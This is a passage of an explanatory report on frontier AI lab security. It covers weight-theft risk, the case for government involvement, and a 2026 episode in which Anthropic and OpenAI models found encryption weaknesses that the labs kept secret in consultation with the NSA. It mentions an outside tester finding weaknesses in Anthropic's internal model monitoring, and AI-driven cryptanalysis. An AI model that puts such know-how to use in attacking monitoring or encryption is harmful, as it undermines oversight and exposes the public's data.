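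That is a fair objection to the exact rating, but Anthropic conceded in its February report that its protections are not meant to stop state attackers with previously unknown hacking techniques, or insiders who can get access to the systems that process the weights. In August it added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers.

Level 5 is much harder to reach than level 3 because the lab must defend against an attacker with 100 times as many people and 1,000 times as much money. Anthropic also expects the defense to get harder, because stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as the company makes distillation more difficult and checks its customers more closely. The scale covers only weights, so a lab could reach level 5 and still lose its training methods through a departing engineer.

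### What a company cannot do alone

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for government help in *Situational Awareness*, the essay he published after OpenAI dismissed him. He concedes that private companies can keep secrets from ordinary industrial spies. Some trading firms keep their strategies secret for years, even though an employee could ruin them by talking to a competitor for an hour. But he thinks a company would lose to a state that made theft its top priority. An unnamed security expert told him that China could probably still steal a lab's model weights even if the lab made an all-out effort to protect them. This is one person's estimate, though it fits what Anthropic now says about itself.

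One obstacle is that labs cannot vet staff as thoroughly as governments can. Before granting a clearance, government investigators examine a person's finances and criminal record, interview friends and relatives, and sometimes use a polygraph. A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from screening job applicants with polygraphs, though this may matter little, since scientists have long doubted that the tests catch spies. Labs also cannot check applicants against intelligence agency files, which probably matters more.

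Some precautions could also be illegal if a company took them on its own initiative. American employers generally may not reject people because of their national origin, or reject refugees and many permanent residents for lacking citizenship. Both rules have exceptions for security requirements that the government imposes, so a lab might break the law by excluding noncitizens from a project unless a classified contract required it. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum. The company had cited export-control law as its reason. The department dropped the case in 2025.

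Excluding staff based on their origin might not improve security. City AM notes that a large share of Silicon Valley's technical staff are of Asian descent and that fear of espionage has already led to awkward boardroom conversations. Such a rule would cast suspicion on thousands of loyal employees, and it would have missed the atomic spy Theodore Hall, who was born in New York.

Companies also lack counterintelligence. A lab can notice strange behavior on its own network, but it cannot legally intercept a foreign agency's messages, which is how the United States identified Klaus Fuchs. It cannot threaten a leaker with the Espionage Act either.

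Competition also discourages labs from adopting strict security. If strict security slows a lab's research by 10%, the lab bears the whole delay and may lose recruits to less restrictive rivals, while the entire country benefits from keeping the lab's methods from China. Each lab therefore has a reason to wait for the others. Aschenbrenner argues that the country would do much better to move at 90% speed and keep its lead than to go at full speed and have everything stolen.

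These are good reasons to involve the state, but they support different kinds of involvement. The competition problem disappears if every lab must follow the same rules, which requires a regulator but not a government laboratory. An intelligence agency can warn a company about a spy without running the company. The case for a government project depends mainly on level 5 and on whether the state could reach it.

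### From security rules to a government project

The mildest proposals would leave the labs in charge of their own security but set a minimum standard. OpenAI has asked governments to require frontier developers to secure their systems. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have agencies define hazard levels for AI models, as they already do for nuclear sites and pathogen laboratories, with required safeguards at each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do inside banks.

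A public-private partnership would go further. The government might vet staff for the most sensitive teams, test a lab's defenses and share intelligence about threats. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues for similar government help and cites a 150% rise in China-linked hacking in 2024. The help would have to come early, because some data centers might be impossible to refit for the security they need, as Gladstone warned in a later study. A Gladstone researcher called that prospect "a brutal gut-punch" in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

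Some analysts expect "soft nationalization", in which the state gradually gains control of the labs without buying them. It could station officials inside a company, demand a seat on the board, approve large training runs or decide which customers may use a model. These analysts think the US government would take full ownership only as a last resort, because the companies are worth trillions of dollars and their AI work is hard to separate from the rest of the business. The forecast, made in 2024, has held up fairly well. When the government wanted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, it used export controls and left the company in private hands.

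Aschenbrenner wants much stricter security, with the largest data centers defended like military bases and disconnected from outside networks. Researchers would hold security clearances and work in rooms built to stop eavesdropping, under constant monitoring and with "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". The limits on leaving would be a bigger change for researchers than fingerprint scanners.

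The government's own security record is a reason for caution. Aschenbrenner himself lists the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government among the successes of foreign hackers. He is right that only the government has the necessary experience and legal powers, but a project that put the best models and methods in one place would give spies a single target.

### What tighter security would cost

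Losing talent is the most immediate worry. Dean Ball, then a researcher at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a startup than move to rural North Dakota for a secret project. By one count, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, based on where they earned their first degrees. The count includes people who work in China, so the share at American labs is presumably lower. It would still be large enough that requiring security clearances for all staff would weaken the workforce.

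Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, answers that level 5's harshest rules would apply only to small groups, because most of a lab's staff can do their work without being able to read the weights of its best model. This argument is persuasive for weights but less so for methods, which engineers across a company may need. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets, although only dozens needed the details of any given breakthrough.

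Nobody outside the labs knows how much strict security slows research. Anthropic has been building test environments partly to find out. In May 2026 it wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had put most of its effort into measuring lost productivity and little into physical security. Labs could easily take too long if they set their own pace, but much of the work might stop if a government imposed isolation overnight.

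Classification would also make outside checking harder. In early 2026 an employee of METR, an independent AI evaluator, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. If the government had classified that system, the tester would have needed a clearance and might have been unable to publish anything. Even the developer may not know how its models are used. Anthropic's February report says the company did not monitor how officials used the version of Claude it supplied for secret government networks. Examiners with clearances could do some of this checking, but the public would have to trust their findings.

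The most serious objection to a single government project is that it would concentrate power. When there are several private labs and one makes a bad decision, the others can criticize it, compete with it or hire the people who quit in protest. A merged project would put the most capable models under one chain of command, headed by the president, and keep much of what it did with them secret. This fear is hard to dismiss after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026, which a federal judge found to be illegal punishment for criticism. Common security rules for separate companies would avoid most of the problem, and that is a strong reason to try them first, even if they leave labs at level 4.

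### What researchers already accept

Labs have copied a good deal from the state. After Edward Snowden's disclosures, the National Security Agency began requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks, and Anthropic now requires the same for access to its model weights. OpenAI's staff speak of being "read in" to a project, a phrase intelligence officers use.

| Practice | At frontier labs | In classified programs |
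|---|---|---|
| Limiting who knows | Tented projects at OpenAI; a closed building at Meta | Access only to what a person's job requires |
| Checking staff | Company vetting and monitoring for insider threats | Government investigation, sometimes with a polygraph, and continued monitoring |
| Two-person approval | For Anthropic's model weights | For sensitive data and high-risk tasks |
| Isolated computers | Some systems at OpenAI; prototypes at Anthropic | Standard |
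| Noncitizens | Can usually join | Mostly excluded |

Tenting has annoyed people at OpenAI, but the open letters and well-known resignations of 2026 were about weapons, surveillance and reckless development, not compartments or vetting. If researchers objected strongly to state-style secrecy, some would probably have said so when their employers introduced it. Their silence is imperfect evidence, since they were very highly paid and those who disliked the rules could leave quietly.

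In an older case, scientists accepted such limits before any government ordered them to. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite, which suggested it could be used to build a nuclear reactor. Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd, but eventually gave in. German physicists, who had no access to his figures, relied on a mistaken measurement and turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner regards this as the error that doomed the German bomb, though historians disagree about how much it mattered. Fermi had signed nothing and faced no penalty for publishing, but he knew Szilard and could judge the danger for himself.

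An order to classify a lab's work would therefore change a researcher's day less than many people assume. She may already work in a closed room on a project she can't discuss at lunch, and software may monitor her downloads. The order would change who is allowed in the room, and she could go to prison for talking about the work. She would also be able to learn less about the rules themselves. Anthropic removes sensitive details from the public version of its security roadmap but gives the full text to every full-time employee, so its staff can see what the company is guarding against and argue about it. In a classified program, a researcher might see only the part her job required.

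Her manager can also relax a tent's restrictions if they are slowing the work down, but only an official could relax a classification. Today, if she came to think the whole arrangement was a mistake, she could resign and join another frontier lab within a week. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, there might be no other frontier lab to join, and she might not be free to leave.

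## The 2026 cryptography findings: companies keeping a secret with the state

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in everyday encryption. Both companies kept the details secret and discussed with officials what to reveal. No law or order is publicly known to have required this. The case is the closest so far to a test of whether AI labs will keep a secret for the state, although much of the account comes from anonymous sources.

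### The attacks Anthropic published in July

Anthropic had published its earlier findings. On July 28 it announced that its Mythos Preview model had improved the best attacks on two encryption methods, though neither attack threatened any system in use.

One attack was on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, was considering HAWK as a "post-quantum" standard, one that should withstand future quantum computers. Recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK should have taken about 2^64 steps. The new attack takes about 2^38, or 67 million times fewer. The other attack, on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES, was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones but needs far too much data to be practical.

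According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), each result cost roughly $100,000 in model use. The HAWK attack took about 60 hours, and the researcher who guided the model was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. If finding such weaknesses takes so little money, time and specialist knowledge, a lab can't expect to be the only one looking.

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, gave the government and industry partners advance copies of its results, and then published full papers. It also asked what researchers should do if a model broke a system people relied on, and thought academia, government and industry should work out the answer together. When something like this happened a few months later, the labs and the government seem to have made most of the decisions between them.

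### From private reports to a public warning

VandeHei, who does not name his sources, reports that the labs and the Trump administration had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and a federal AI testing center that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The labs had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

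The New York Times later gave a more specific account, also from unnamed sources. According to Slashdot's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found "a serious mathematical attack" on elliptic-curve cryptography in October, and OpenAI largely replicated it in November. This kind of cryptography protects web browsing, bank transactions and cryptocurrencies.

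In elliptic-curve cryptography, a computer picks a secret number, adds a publicly known point on a curve to itself that many times, and publishes the resulting point. This is quick because the computer can take shortcuts by doubling. On the most common curves, the best published method for working backward from the published point to the secret number takes about 2^128 steps, far more than all the world's computers could manage. A mathematical weakness is a way to work backward in fewer steps.

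The number of steps that remain determines who can use the attack. Roughly, a criminal group with rented computers might be able to run a shortcut that needed 2^60 steps, while one that needed 2^75 might take a government with a million chips about a year for each key. The Times could not establish how severe the real weakness is. Some of its sources said the attack was more than theoretical and did not need a quantum computer, and one said it appeared to affect only a weaker version of the system. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said there was no current concern about criminals using AI to carry out such an attack, which suggests that it still takes a lot of computing power.

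The government then reportedly asked the labs to stop looking for more. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei was less sure that every lab had complied. The Times reported that the NSA also wanted further work limited to small teams coordinating closely with the agency.

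The table separates what companies and officials have said publicly from what rests on unnamed sources.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Labs begin private talks with the government about their progress | Unnamed sources |
| July 28 | Anthropic publishes its attacks on HAWK and weakened AES | Public statement |
| October | Anthropic finds the elliptic-curve weakness and puts its cryptography research on hold | Unnamed sources |
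| November | OpenAI largely replicates the finding; Google halts its research | Unnamed sources |
| Late November | Rumors spread online | Public posts, mostly unverified |
| December 2 | The NSA warns of the discoveries and urges faster upgrades | Public statement |
| December 3 | The Times reports the request to pause | Unnamed sources |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found weaknesses | Public statement |
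| December 6 | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering new rules | Unnamed sources |
| December 7 | The Times reports that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography | Unnamed sources |
| December 8 | The NSA denies that it is slowing technology | Public statement |

The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) reports that the NSA, in its denial, said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping to defend the companies against foreign spies. This does not directly contradict the reports of a pause, because the agency could have asked labs to stop one kind of research and still believed that it was not slowing technology as a whole.

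### How the companies kept the findings secret

The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published on December 5 is the best evidence of how the arrangement worked, because both companies signed it. They wrote that they had reported the weaknesses promptly and had since consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They also said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they did not mention a pause.

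Both companies also said they were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A lab can usually protect a discovery by limiting who hears about it, but that was not enough here because a customer might ask a powerful enough model to find the same weakness again.

Nobody has publicly reported a classification order or any other binding order. The findings came from the companies' own research, which the government generally has no power to classify. One US official told the Times that the NSA did not believe it had legal authority to impose binding restrictions. That remark is evidence against a secret order, though one is hard to rule out completely.

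The NSA may want more control. Reuters' sources said it had shown the companies proposed rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, give the agency a first look at significant findings, and limit how far customers could use AI to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The NSA's influence reportedly extends beyond cryptography. VandeHei writes that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them. He considers it the only federal agency with the staff and technical skill to test the most advanced models by attacking them. But he does not identify any model that the agency held back or explain what standards it applied, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews are careful or arbitrary. He does not know why the administration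 keeps the reviews quiet, though he calls its handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking".

### How word got out

According to VandeHei, the secret held for months. By late November, people outside the labs had noticed what The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* calls "vague social media posts from employees". Some researchers also claimed to have seen the findings.

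Some of these hints may not have been about the elliptic-curve weakness. Anthropic was also about to publish papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, and rumors about the two discoveries were easy to confuse. An employee who boasted about a paper due out in a few days was not revealing a state secret, even if it looked that way later.

On December 2 the government confirmed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption already in use. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some of the reactions. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed but could not give all the details yet. He told people to assume that the problem affected anything using elliptic curves or RSA, two widely used forms of cryptography.

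Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred a more precise answer from the public wording. The NSA had attributed the discoveries to AI companies and had not mentioned a major advance in quantum computers, so he reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary computers. He concluded that the common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The Times's report five days later was broadly consistent with this, although its sources did not identify the curves.

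The companies chose not to reveal exactly when they made their discoveries, but the Times published the months two days after their statement. By then, outsiders also knew which lab had reportedly found the weakness first and what kind of cryptography it affected, though the method has not become public.

It is much easier to leak the existence of a result than the method, and even a hint that may seem harmless to an employee has some value to a rival. A foreign research team that saw only a small chance of finding a weakness in elliptic curves might not have thought the search worth the money. The team now has good reason to believe that a weakness exists and that today's AI models can help find it, though it still has to do the mathematics.

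### How soon someone else could find it

The labs' statement and the Times's account differ slightly on how OpenAI reached the result. The companies wrote that they had "separately" found weaknesses, whereas the Times reported that OpenAI had "largely replicated" Anthropic's findings. OpenAI may have worked without any help, or a hint about Anthropic's result may have been enough. Either way, a competitor with comparable models reached the result within about a month, which suggests that the method would be hard to keep secret for years.

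One of Reuters' sources pointed to estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. If the estimates are right, then by about January 2027 Chinese models might be able to find a weakness that was discovered in October. It could take longer, because a foreign lab would have to choose to look for it and then check the result, which can be slow. Anthropic's researchers took nearly a month to become confident in the AES attack, which the model had produced in about a week.

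Replacing the vulnerable encryption will take longer than that. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that the American and British authorities had set a goal of upgrading by the start of 2031. Secrecy could give the best-prepared companies a head start, but it is unlikely to protect everyone until they have upgraded.

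### Whether to delay the research

Officials had good reasons to want a delay. If the labs published the method at once, foreign intelligence services could use it before banks and governments had replaced their systems. According to the Times, officials mainly worried that a country such as China could use enormous computing power to find the same weakness. They also feared that China could then decrypt data it had stolen over roughly the past 15 years. Upgrading now will not protect that data, so even a short delay may be worthwhile for older secrets.

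VandeHei also reports a fear that China could steal the labs' work. This is a reason to pause the research as well as to withhold it, since nobody can steal a result the lab has not produced. The argument is fairly strong because Anthropic admits it could not reliably stop a determined state attacker.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued in Fortune on December 4 for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She wrote that nobody could assume such discoveries would stay within one country or a few labs. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her the next day and added that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving attempts to break them. Finding a weakness early also gives defenders time to fix it. If a lab stops looking, they are left depending on systems that someone else may already be able to break.

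Goldwasser's argument is stronger against a long pause than a short one. In a few weeks, a lab might be able to move the work to a small, well-protected team, which would reduce the risk of a leak without ending the research. The NSA reportedly asked for something similar. But Reuters's sources described a virtual standstill at the leading labs. If that continues, the labs will learn less about which other systems are vulnerable, just when their customers most need to know.

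The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that restrictions would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The US government tried to control advanced encryption in the 1990s and failed. The comparison is imperfect because the government was then trying to stop the spread of software that many people wanted. Hiding one attack from a few capable rivals for several months is easier, but hiding it permanently may not be.

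### A warning that people could not check

The December 2 warning called for upgrades but didn't list the weak systems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the government would not identify the affected encryption and that the experts who could explain it were staying quiet. He thought cryptographers should be briefed and allowed to talk, and that NIST, rather than the NSA, should speak for the government.

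The NSA has a conflict of interest in advising the public on this weakness, because it protects American communications but also breaks other countries' codes, and secret weaknesses can help it do that. Nobody has shown that the agency wanted to exploit this one, and it did warn people. But readers who have only the NSA's word for the danger cannot tell how much its codebreaking work influenced what it left out.

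Officials could point out that most people should eventually move to post-quantum standards whichever cryptographic system is weak, but a bank with thousands of systems has to decide which to replace first. Prince told people to assume that RSA was also unsafe, while Valsorda thought RSA might serve as a temporary substitute. The government knew more than it published and could have helped the bank decide whose advice to follow, although naming the weak cryptographic system would also have told attackers where to look.

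The lack of detail added to the confusion over Anthropic's two discoveries. The lattice papers described theoretical weaknesses in two of the post-quantum algorithms that people were supposed to adopt, while the secret finding affected some of the older systems they were supposed to stop using. Someone who mixed up the two might have put off the upgrade the NSA wanted. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes increasingly dire speculation online, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell sharply. On December 3, four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to a more secure type of address.

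Secrecy also meant that only some of the public were briefed. Cloudflare could plan its upgrade with some knowledge of the problem, while a hospital or a small software company, which had never agreed to the secrecy, had to guess from the public statements. The government did at least admit that it was withholding something, which let outsiders argue about the decision, but for several months before that they didn't know anything was being withheld.

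### How willing the companies and their researchers were

On a podcast released on December 6, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government "correctly has decided they get to make" the decision about who sees such work and when. He described encryption as something of a special case, so his remarks don't imply that he would let the government decide who sees OpenAI's training methods.

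The researchers may have been less willing. Reuters' two sources said AI researchers and cryptographers were frustrated by the pause, but their reported complaint was about stopping work, not keeping the attack secret. Someone could want to hide the method from foreign spies and still want to find out what else was broken. Nobody has surveyed the researchers involved, and the people who spoke to Reuters may not be typical.

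It is also unclear how free the companies were to refuse. Earlier in the year the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and excluded it from Pentagon systems, so a request from it carried some pressure even without a legal penalty. But the companies had their own reasons to cooperate. They use the same vulnerable encryption as everyone else, and neither would want customers to blame it for a wave of break-ins. Their cooperation is therefore good evidence that a lab will keep a secret at the state's request when it agrees about the danger, but weak evidence of what it would do if it disagreed.

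The details have stayed out of public view for about two months, if the Times has the date of discovery right. This shows that a voluntary arrangement can work for a short time, but it is little evidence that one can last the years some organizations will need to upgrade. The method could also have been stolen without the public knowing, since a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to hide the theft.

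Formal rules could make cooperation harder. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to look at it. The labs could ask for exemptions or restrict the research to American staff, but with that restriction, people who had helped find the weaknesses could no longer help fix them.
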